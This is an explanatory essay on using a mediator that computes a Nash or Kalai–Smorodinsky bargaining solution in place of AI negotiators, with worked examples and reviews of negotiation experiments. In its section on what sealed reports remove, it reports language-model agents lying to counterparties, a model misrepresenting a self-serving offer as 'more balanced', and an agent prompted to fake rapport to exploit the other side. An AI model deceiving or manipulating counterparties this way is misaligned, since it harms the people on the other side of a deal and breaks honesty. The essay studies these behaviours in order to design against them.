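# Replacing AI negotiators with a mediator that computes a bargaining solution

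## Delegates, a mediator and two bargaining formulas

A bargaining problem arises when two or more people could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. For example, a buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale but want different prices. People have long used agents to bargain for them, and some of those agents are now AI systems. A delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, either by negotiating or by reporting that person's preferences.

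*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents of unequal capability negotiate, the weaker one predictably loses. It warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents. It also mentions two remedies, suggested by other writers, that keep the negotiation but try to make the negotiators more evenly matched: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability.

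A more radical remedy replaces the negotiation with a central mechanism, the mediator. Each delegate only reports what its person wants, and the mediator uses a published formula to compute the agreement from the reports. The two usual candidates for the formula come from cooperative bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that the mathematician John Nash founded in 1950. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. Would such a mediator remove the effect of negotiating skill? Skill here means whatever lets one delegate get more than another that is in the same position and serves the same preferences.

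### From preferences to an agreement

The procedure starts with elicitation, in which someone, normally the delegate, finds out what the person wants in enough detail to compare every possible agreement. Both formulas need a utility function, which represents a person's preferences, including those over gambles, as numbers. A ranking of the agreements is not enough. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) took the idea of a utility function from the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suitable numbers exist if a person can rank any two prospects and ranks gambles consistently with their outcomes. The value of a gamble is then the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

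A delegate could find these numbers by asking about hypothetical gambles. The best deal counts as 1 and the worst as 0. If the person would be equally happy with a middling deal for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the best deal and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling deal is worth 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b.

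The delegates then send their utility functions to the mediator, which has to turn them into a problem that a formula can solve. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains this step with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union before it becomes a member. Every tariff rate is a possible agreement with some utility for the Union and some for the candidate, so the mediator can plot each agreement as a point with two coordinates. These points make up the feasible set.

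The feasible set also contains lotteries. A couple who cannot agree whether to spend Sunday at the park or the cinema can agree to toss a coin, and each person's utility from the coin toss is the average of their utilities from the two outings. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points also lies inside it. Both formulas rely on this property.

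One more point matters as much as all the others. The disagreement point holds the utilities that the parties get if there is no agreement. In the tariff example, the candidate keeps its old tariff and stays outside the Union. Any party can bring this outcome about alone, simply by refusing, whereas an agreement needs everyone's consent. So the mediator considers only agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. (What would happen without an agreement is itself often in dispute, and someone has to settle it before the mediator can start.)

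For some of the remaining agreements, another feasible agreement would be better for someone and worse for nobody. An agreement with no such alternative is Pareto efficient. Both formulas are designed to select efficient agreements so that the mediator doesn't miss these improvements.

Finally, the mediator applies the formula and carries out the result. If the result is a lottery, it also makes the random draw.

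By this stage the mediator has kept only the feasible set and the disagreement point. Two negotiations with the same utilities therefore get the same answer, even if one is about tariffs and the other about where children spend Christmas. Kıbrıs notes that critics of cooperative game theory have objected to this. He also distinguishes between reading a bargaining formula as a description and reading it as a prescription. Nash offered his as a description of what rational bargainers would agree to, while others read such a formula as a prescription that an arbitrator might use. The mediator proposal treats the formula as a prescription, though some of the arguments for it rely on the descriptive reading.

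### Where the idea has come up

The closest thing to a working version is Mediator.ai, a service that appeared in April 2026. Its developer, who posts as sanity, explained in *Show HN* that the idea came from hiring a human mediator for a prenuptial agreement and finding no systematic process behind the result. Nash's solution seemed to offer one, but it requires utility functions, which even experts struggle to write down for a complicated deal. Language models turned out to be poor at estimating utilities directly but good at comparing two drafts, and enough comparisons yield an estimate. In the service, a language model interviews each party. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly varies and recombines draft agreements, keeping those that score best, to search for terms that all parties are likely to accept.

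In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) also envision a central mediator that serves either people or AI proxies. They worry about the first step, because a person or a language model may know which outcome is better but be unable to put a number on it, or may prefer to keep the number private.

For the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a team built personal AI representatives to speak for people in discussions, put them online and ran deliberations with real people. A delegate in the mediator proposal has less to do, since it never has to persuade anyone.

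The same mathematics applies when one AI system has to serve many people who want different things. The "agreement" is then the system's objective. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues for giving everyone's values some influence over what a very capable AI pursues, partly to reduce the risk that a single mistaken moral theory determines its goals. One way to formalize that idea is a Nash bargain over everyone's utilities.

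The older answer to this problem is to add utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out the theorem behind it, by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The theorem does not specify the weights. The Nash solution multiplies gains instead of adding utilities. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) treats it as a contractualist alternative that models an agreement between the parties, even though they never communicate.

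Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. The standard method pools everyone's comparisons, which can miss a compromise between groups. Zhong and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each group, then choose one policy for all of them, with the Nash product as one of the available rules. For example, if half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1, every pair of options ties in the pooled comparisons. When the groups are kept separate, the product of their utilities is 0 for A, ¼ for B and 0 for C, so the Nash product selects B, the compromise.

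A coin toss between A and C would also give each group an expected utility of ½, for a product of ¼. Bargaining solutions determine only the parties' utilities, so when several agreements deliver the same utilities, the mediator needs another rule to choose among them.

On a smaller scale, *Bargaining Over Bias* has stakeholders bargain over settings that designers usually choose alone, such as how large a disparity an AI system may show and how heavily to weigh the harm. It proposes a protocol that combines a median with a Nash step and compares it with other protocols using 20 simulated stakeholders.

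### The formulas

Write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities that two parties get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement, among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

With n parties, the product simply has n factors:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

A product is small whenever one of its factors is small, so the formula tends to rule out agreements that give one party almost nothing. But it doesn't require equal gains. A change that cuts one party's gain by 10% still increases the product if it raises the other's by more than about 11%.

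The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs one more quantity. A party's aspiration payoff, a₁ or a₂, is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. For two parties, the solution is the efficient agreement at which

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

On a graph, a straight line connects the disagreement point to the point where both parties would get their aspiration payoffs. The second point is normally outside the feasible set, and the solution is where the line leaves that set.

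For n parties, the usual version maximises the smallest of the n fractions (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ). *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which uses the formula to train prediction models that treat groups fairly, points out that with more than two parties it can yield several solutions or inefficient ones. Suppose that two parties have to divide one unit of utility between them, while a third can have anything up to 1 at no cost to the others. The first two cannot both get more than ½, so the smallest fraction cannot exceed ½. The formula therefore allows the third party to get anything from ½ to 1.

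Imai (1983) repaired this in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* by characterising a modified solution for n parties that is unique and efficient. The lexicographic rule first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, the third party gets its full 1. A mediator for large groups would need this version or something like it.

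### The axioms behind them

The reason to use these two formulas is that each is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. The two sets have three axioms in common.

- **Pareto efficiency.** The rule always picks an efficient agreement.
- **Symmetry.** Parties whose positions are interchangeable in the model get equal utility.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility function leaves the agreement unchanged.

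In the tariff negotiation, suppose that a tariff rate of t gives the Union a utility of 1 − t and the candidate a utility of t, and that both get 0 from disagreement. Both formulas choose a tariff of ½. If the Union's delegate reports 2(1 − t) instead, the tariff is still ½, as Kıbrıs shows, so a delegate gains nothing by multiplying all its utilities by the same positive number.

Despite scale invariance, both solutions depend on the spacing of each party's utilities as well as their order, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. Two parties have to pick a number between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and the second wants 1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance from its favourite number, or 1 if they disagree. Both formulas choose ½. If the first party's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, that party still ranks all the numbers in the same order, but the Nash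 solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. Gupta and colleagues prove that a mediator given only the direction in which each party would like to move cannot in general find either solution. They propose a different rule that needs only those directions and each party's favourite outcome.

The two lists differ in their fourth axiom. Nash's, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the rule to choose the same agreement again if some of the others are removed from the feasible set. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair when many others are possible should still consider it fair when fewer are.

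Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that axiom with individual monotonicity. If new agreements become possible and no one's aspiration payoff rises except perhaps one party's, that party must not end up worse off.

The Nash solution can break this rule. Suppose two parties can each gain at most 1, and the best available compromise gives each of them 0.75. The Nash solution selects that compromise. Now a new deal becomes available that gives the first party 1 and the second party 0.7. All the earlier deals are still available, and neither party's aspiration payoff has changed. But the new deal raises the product of the gains from about 0.56 to 0.70, so the Nash solution switches to it and the second party loses 0.05. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead uses the new deal in a lottery that gives each party an expected gain of about 0.77.

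I would not call either axiom obviously right.

### Nash's barter example

Nash illustrated his solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. The utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of the goods in it. We assume for now that both delegates report these utilities truthfully.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
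| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Without a trade, Bill's goods are worth 12 to Bill and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. Nash set each man's utility to zero at this point, so that only gains from trade count.

There are 512 ways to divide nine goods between two people, but few of them are efficient. To find those, divide each good's utility to Bill by its utility to Jack. The pen comes out at 10, the box and the toy at 4, the knife at 3, the ball at 2, the whip, bat and hat at 1, and the book at ½. Efficient trades give Bill the goods at the top of this list and Jack the goods at the bottom, and the only question is where to draw the line. These are the main candidates:

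| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen, toy | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Book, whip, ball, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Book, whip, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Book, whip | Pen, toy, knife | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Book | Pen, toy, knife | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash solution is the third row. Bill receives goods worth 20 and gives up goods worth 8, for a gain of 12. Jack receives goods worth 9 and gives up goods worth 4, for a gain of 5. Lotteries between neighbouring rows do not increase the product of the two gains, because it rises to 60 at this row and falls after it. The two gains are in different units, so they do not show that Bill did better than Jack.

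For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the mediator first needs the aspiration payoffs. Bill's is 18, from the last row, where Jack only breaks even. Jack's is 8.5, which he gets when Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen alone and a coin toss decides whether Bill also gives up the box, leaving Bill with no gain on average.

The solution must give both the same fraction of these amounts. No row in the table does, but a lottery between the second and third rows can. Along the line between those rows, Jack's gain is 9 minus a third of Bill's gain. Setting Jack's gain equal to 8.5/18 of Bill's gives Bill 324/29, or about 11.17, and Jack 153/29, or about 5.28. Each gets 18/29 of his largest possible gain, about 62%. They make the same trade as before, except that Jack keeps the knife with probability 4/29, or roughly 14%.

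Under the Nash solution Bill gets 67% of the largest possible gain and Jack 59%, so the Nash formula slightly favors Bill here. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a similar general tendency for the Nash solution to respond more strongly when one party has a bargaining advantage. It also mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

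The disagreement over the fourth axiom shows up when some trades are ruled out. Suppose Jack can no longer make any deal that gives him more than 6. Neither formula had chosen such a deal. The Nash solution stays at 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 13.2 for Bill and 4.4 for Jack, almost a unit of utility less for Jack than before, because his aspiration payoff has dropped from 8.5 to 6.

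Bill and Jack made no offers and set no deadlines, and a delegate skilled at bluffing would have had no conversation in which to bluff. The mediator needed only eighteen numbers, a record of who owned what, and a formula. But the delegates supplied the numbers, and Nash assumed in his model that the two bargainers were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences. The main views differ on whether skill still matters once a formula has replaced haggling.

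## The case that a computing mediator removes negotiating skill

The argument for the mediator starts from the idea that delegates cannot gain an advantage through negotiating skill if they never make offers. How much this would help depends on how much skill affects the outcome when delegates do negotiate, which several recent experiments have measured.

### A market with two kinds of delegate

The most realistic of them is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers became that agent's instructions. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone.

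Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, and people exchanged their belongings afterwards. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

A person's instructions and belongings were the same in every run, so a comparison between runs can isolate what the model contributed.

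| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, Opus had a statistically significant effect on the number of deals and on prices, but not on the chance of a sale or on satisfaction. The price effects are small in dollars but substantial relative to the median sale price of $12. In one case the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Anthropic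 cautions that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight of the survey respondents had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had bought and sold, and 11 preferred the Haiku results. With so few people, that split is consistent with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. If people cannot tell that their agent is losing them money, they have little reason to complain or switch, so a remedy that depends on them doing so will not work well.

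Participants also could not make up the difference by asking for a tougher negotiator. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

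In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

Instructions can matter more when people work hard on them. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, then ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents tended to beat ruthless ones. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the winning prompt made its agent prepare by analysing each issue and deciding when to walk away. It doesn't matter here whether an advantage comes from the model or the prompt, because either way one person gets more than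 another would have got in the same position.

### How far the effect extends

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers compared unequal pairs with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, acted for both sides. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less.

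*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's account of the study, describes the 14% as lost profit, but the underlying figures are sale prices. A seller's costs do not fall with the price, so the loss as a share of profit must have been larger than 14%. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so the homes dominate these results, and the percentages for a phone could be quite different.

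But a stronger model is not always the better bargainer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was. Between models from the same company, the more capable one took the larger share of the gains, and swapping their roles as buyer and seller shifted the split by about 17 percentage points. This pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

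Even when a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the average buyer got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen. This weakens the proposal to pair agents only with others of similar capability, because two agents with the same credential could still have bargaining styles that reliably favor one of them. A mediator's solution would not depend on either agent's style or capability.

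*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, gives the broadest picture. It tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about dividing items, agreeing a treaty and funding shared projects. More capable models increased the total gains, but they also took more from weaker opponents. An earlier thesis with the same title (2026) used the Nash solution as the measure of a fair share in the first two games. A mediator using Nash's formula would give each side that share.

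Humans also get a smaller share than GPT-5, at least when price is the only issue. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business-school students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5 over the price of a property, and GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the gains on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, after extra coaching, the students got 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half.

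*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI agents in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The researchers recruited 216 people, then repeated their games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or purpose-built statistical agents. In the version with three colours, people obtained 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o 62%. GPT-4o made cautious, generous offers that other copies of it usually accepted, while people made offers that were closer to an equal split and were refused more often. Two kinds of negotiator can therefore do about equally well among their own kind while behaving quite differently. Because the groups never mixed, the results do not show who would have won a contest between them. No type of player averaged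 more than 80% of the possible gains in any version, so haggling left at least a fifth of them unused on average. A mediator that knew the players' true valuations could pick an efficient trade directly, although not necessarily the one with the largest total gain.

Most of these models are old by now. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller, both played by the same model, bargained over a single item. When each knew the other's valuation and they could exchange up to six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of the gains if they spoke first and 17.4% if the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5 came much closer to an even split. The conversation therefore still matters with newer models, but how much it matters varies widely between them. There is less evidence on what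 happens when the newest models face weaker ones, since this study mostly paired each model with itself.

Waiting until everyone has an excellent delegate may not be enough. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues from its own negotiation games that greater general capability does not guarantee rational or fair outcomes. In the tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a negotiator trained on isolated negotiations did badly once rival agents competed with it for the same scarce customers. A delegate that does well in testing may therefore do badly in the market where its owner needs it.

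### What a one-shot report deletes

Negotiating skill consists of separate advantages. If each delegate sends the mediator one sealed report containing only a utility function, and the mediator opens all the reports together, delegates cannot use most of these advantages.

Opening offers are the clearest case. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and ended up with $35. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) finds that in simulated car sales with ten terms to settle, the final agreements followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed what the agents actually valued. *LLM Rationalis?* finds that language models, unlike human negotiators, tend to fix on the extremes of the range in which a deal is possible, regardless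 of their leverage. The mediator's formula does not use opening offers, so a delegate cannot gain by making an ambitious one.

Timing includes who speaks first, who can wait longer and who makes the last offer before a deadline. In the supply-contract experiments, the levels of patience written into the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how they divided the gains. Liang and Xu point out that a company can set this level freely, telling its agent to bargain as if it were patient even when delay would hurt it. Sealed reports remove the first speaker and the rounds of waiting. They have to stay sealed, because a delegate that could read the other's report before sending its own would regain the advantage of moving second.

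Persuasion disappears for a similar reason. One successful agent in the 180,000-negotiation competition had instructions to act like a therapist, build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. In the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even split. Neither rapport nor a flattering description of an offer can influence a mediator that accepts only numerical utilities. If the mediator were a language model that also read arguments, the delegates would compete to write better ones.

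Bluffing helps a little in ordinary negotiations. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge the transcripts of the PieArena negotiations and found that agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Several models lied more when only the price was at stake, probably because the other side cannot check a story about costs or a rival offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in those over price alone. With a mediator, no delegate can tell the other side such a story. A delegate could still put a false number in its report to the mediator, but that is a separate objection.

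Understanding the other side does not always help a negotiator. In the simulated car sales, Cosentino and colleagues gave some sellers a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The sellers understood the list well but used it mainly to accommodate the buyer, which left buyers better off and sellers worse off. Some newer models exploit what they know. In a trading game, GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many counteroffers that raised its own gain and reduced the total when it learned the other side's exact values instead of just their order. In the consumer market, buyers' agents disclosed their budgets when sellers asked, and the sellers then aimed their prices at those budgets, sometimes going above the retail price. A mediator also needs this sensitive information to apply the formula, but it does not have to pass it on to the other side.

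Stamina matters when one side can keep bargaining after the other would rather settle. In the consumer market, buyers' agents with generous budgets often accepted the first price they could afford. Some weaker agents instead kept asking for a discount after the seller had reached its limit, until the negotiation ran out of rounds. With a mediator, each side submits a single report, so neither needs the stamina to keep bargaining.

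The mediator also protects people against plain mistakes, because it excludes any contract that would lose money for either party. In the supply-contract experiments, pairs of the weakest models agreed to such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with none for pairs of the strongest.

A mediator for two parties leaves one advantage in place, the ability to find suitable partners, because it begins work after the parties have found each other. Opus agents in Project Deal completed about two more deals per person, which probably came partly from this ability. To remove this advantage as well, the mediator would have to run the whole market, collecting everyone's preferences and choosing all the trades at once.

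### The claim, stated exactly

The argument does not depend on any of these experiments being typical. It follows from what the mediator takes as input. Write S for the feasible set, d for the disagreement point and F for the published formula. The parties then get the utilities

F(S, d).

The identity of the delegates appears nowhere in this expression. In a negotiation, by contrast, the result can also depend on the two models, their prompts, who spoke first and everything they said. This gives the central claim of the view:

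*With the same true reports, the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, the outcome does not depend on which model speaks for whom.*

Project Deal does not give both parties' limits for the folding bike, so this example assumes that the seller would accept anything from $30, the buyer would pay up to $80, and each values every dollar equally. At a price of p, the seller gains p − 30 and the buyer gains 80 − p. The product of the gains is largest at $55. Each party could gain at most $50, so $55 also gives them the same fraction of their largest possible gains. Both formulas therefore set the price at $55, regardless of whether Opus or Haiku represents each party. In the actual market, changing the seller's model changed the price by $27.

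Because the bargaining solution is scale invariant, one honest delegate can score a person's options from 0 to 1 and another can score them from −50 to 200 without changing the agreement. The mediator's rule for breaking ties also has to be fixed in advance.

The claim is only that a person cannot do better by hiring a better negotiator. They could still do better because they have a good alternative to the deal or a relaxed attitude to risk. The claim would also be true of any fixed formula, even one that always gave sellers 90% of the gains. Equal treatment for parties in interchangeable positions also requires the symmetry axiom, and critics dispute what that axiom assumes.

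A second argument is that a mediator using Nash's solution gives the parties the bargain that two equally skilled, rational people would reach, without either having to pay for a skilled negotiator. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model leads to essentially the same solution. In that model, two rational parties take turns making offers, and both lose by delaying. The solution emerges as the only equilibrium in which neither side relies on threats that it would not carry out.

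The closest experimental test supports part of this. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. With full information about both sides, it achieved nearly the best possible result. By contrast, agents negotiating directly in the same markets did worse when they knew the exact values of each other's preferences than when they knew only the order. But this mediator used neither bargaining formula, and the experimenters supplied the true values, so nobody had to find out what a real person wanted.

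### What the view has to assume

The parties have to agree on the formula before the mediator uses it. In Nash's barter example, Bill does better under the Nash solution and Jack under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If their delegates could argue about the choice after seeing the results, the better negotiator might win. A law, a platform's terms or an agreement made long before the dispute could set the formula.

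The mediator has to be neutral, and the parties need a way to check that it is. A published formula helps, since anyone who has the reports can repeat the calculation. But the reports are sensitive, because they may reveal that a buyer who hopes to pay $500 would go as high as $1,000, which a seller would like to know before their next deal. A company that runs the mediator and also sells one of the delegates would have a conflict of interest. Someone also has to decide which agreements are possible and what happens if the parties don't reach one. If the delegates list the possible agreements, a more inventive delegate may add one that suits its own side, and the condition that the feasible set is the same no longer holds.

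Above all, the reports have to be accurate and honest. Accuracy takes some skill, because the delegate has to work out its person's utility function. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. An honest delegate sends the true numbers even when false ones would get its person a better deal.

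## The objection that the symmetry axiom assumes equal strength

The mediator's equal treatment of the parties depends on the symmetry axiom. Critics object that this axiom assumes the parties are equally strong. If so, a mediator built on it takes for granted the equality it is meant to bring about.

### What the axiom requires

Nash stated the symmetry axiom for two people who both have a utility of zero at the disagreement point. Suppose their utilities can be scaled so that whenever the first person can get a while the second gets b, the first can also get b while the second gets a. The rule must then choose a point at which both get the same utility on those scales.

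Kıbrıs gives a version for n parties. Write F(S, d) for the utilities that the rule selects and π for any reshuffling of the parties. Symmetry requires that

if π(S) = S and π(d) = d for every π, then F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d) = … = Fₙ(S, d).

Anonymity is a stronger requirement that covers every problem, symmetric or otherwise:

F(π(S), π(d)) = π(F(S, d)) for every π.

Under an anonymous rule, parties who trade positions also trade results. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If the two men had started with each other's goods and tastes, an anonymous rule would have to give Bill 5 and Jack 12. The symmetry axiom doesn't constrain the result here, because the two men's positions are not interchangeable.

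Any anonymous rule is also symmetric, because if reordering the parties never changes the problem, it cannot change the result either, so everyone must get the same. The converse fails. A rule could split the gains equally in symmetric problems and favour the first party on the list in all others. Since real negotiations are almost never perfectly symmetric, that rule would protect hardly anyone. People who use a mediator need anonymity, which the Nash solution provides because it maximises the product of the parties' gains, and that product does not depend on their order.

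### Nash's two accounts

The objection is that Nash's theory does not cover a negotiation between a strong delegate and a weak one. His 1950 paper idealises the two people as highly rational, able to compare their own desires accurately, equal in bargaining skill, and fully aware of each other's tastes. Nash writes that the symmetry axiom "expresses equality of bargaining skill".

Nash later changed his mind in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where he extended the theory to a wider class of situations and called it a mistake to read the axiom as a statement about equal bargaining ability. He now took the axiom to mean that the only differences that matter are those in the mathematical description of the game, such as the players' utilities and strategies. To Nash, "bargaining ability" suggested skill at duping people, and nobody can dupe a fully rational, fully informed person. Ordinary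 haggling works because information is imperfect and each side tries to mislead the other about what it wants.

This change does not fully answer the objection. Nash no longer assumes that the parties are equally skilled, but he does assume that they are rational and informed enough for skill to make no difference. The Haiku agent that sold a folding bike for $38, when an Opus agent got $65 from the same buyer, plainly did not meet that condition. A mediator comes closer to Nash's conditions than a negotiation does because it has both parties' utility functions, but only if the parties report them truthfully.

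### Where the proof uses symmetry

Nash's proof that only his solution satisfies all four of his axioms is short and uses symmetry only once. The proof sets the disagreement point at zero for both parties.

1. Find the feasible agreement with the largest product u₁ × u₂. There is one because the feasible set is bounded and includes its own edge, and there is only one because the set is convex.
2. Change the units so that this agreement becomes the point (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this.
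3. No feasible point now has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose that some point (a, b) did. By convexity, the point a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) to (a, b) would also be feasible. Its product would be 1 + ε(a + b − 2) + ε²(a − 1)(b − 1). For a small enough ε this is more than 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. Draw a square that contains the whole feasible set, has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂.
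5. Pretend that the square is the feasible set. **Symmetry** then requires equal utilities, and efficiency requires a point on the line. Only (1, 1) satisfies both.
6. Remove the parts of the square that are not really feasible. The point (1, 1) remains, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose it again.

We can check this with Bill and Jack's trades. If we divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, the Nash trade becomes (1, 1), which adds up to 2. The trades on either side of it in the earlier table become (0.5, 1.4) and about (1.17, 0.8), which add up to 1.9 and about 1.97.

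Bill and Jack's situation is not symmetric at any stage of this argument. The proof constructs a larger, symmetric situation that contains theirs, uses the axiom to find its solution, and then applies that solution to the original. An axiom about interchangeable parties can therefore decide cases between parties who differ greatly.

### What happens without it

Without symmetry, step 5 no longer selects the midpoint. The rule could instead choose the point on the line that gives the first party two thirds of the total, and the other axioms would carry that choice over to every other problem. This produces a family of rules, which Anbarci and Sun trace to a 1972 paper by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. With bargaining weights of p for the first party and 1 − p for the second, the mediator maximises

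(u₁ − d₁)ᵖ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

According to Kıbrıs, these weighted Nash rules are the only ones that satisfy the other three axioms.

Suppose that two parties have to divide one unit of something, that each values it linearly, and that both get nothing if they disagree. If the first party gets x, the mediator maximises xᵖ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵖ. The logarithm of this expression, p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), peaks at the same place, where

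p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x).

The solution is x = p. A party with a weight of 2/3 therefore gets 2/3 of the unit, and parties with equal weights get half each.

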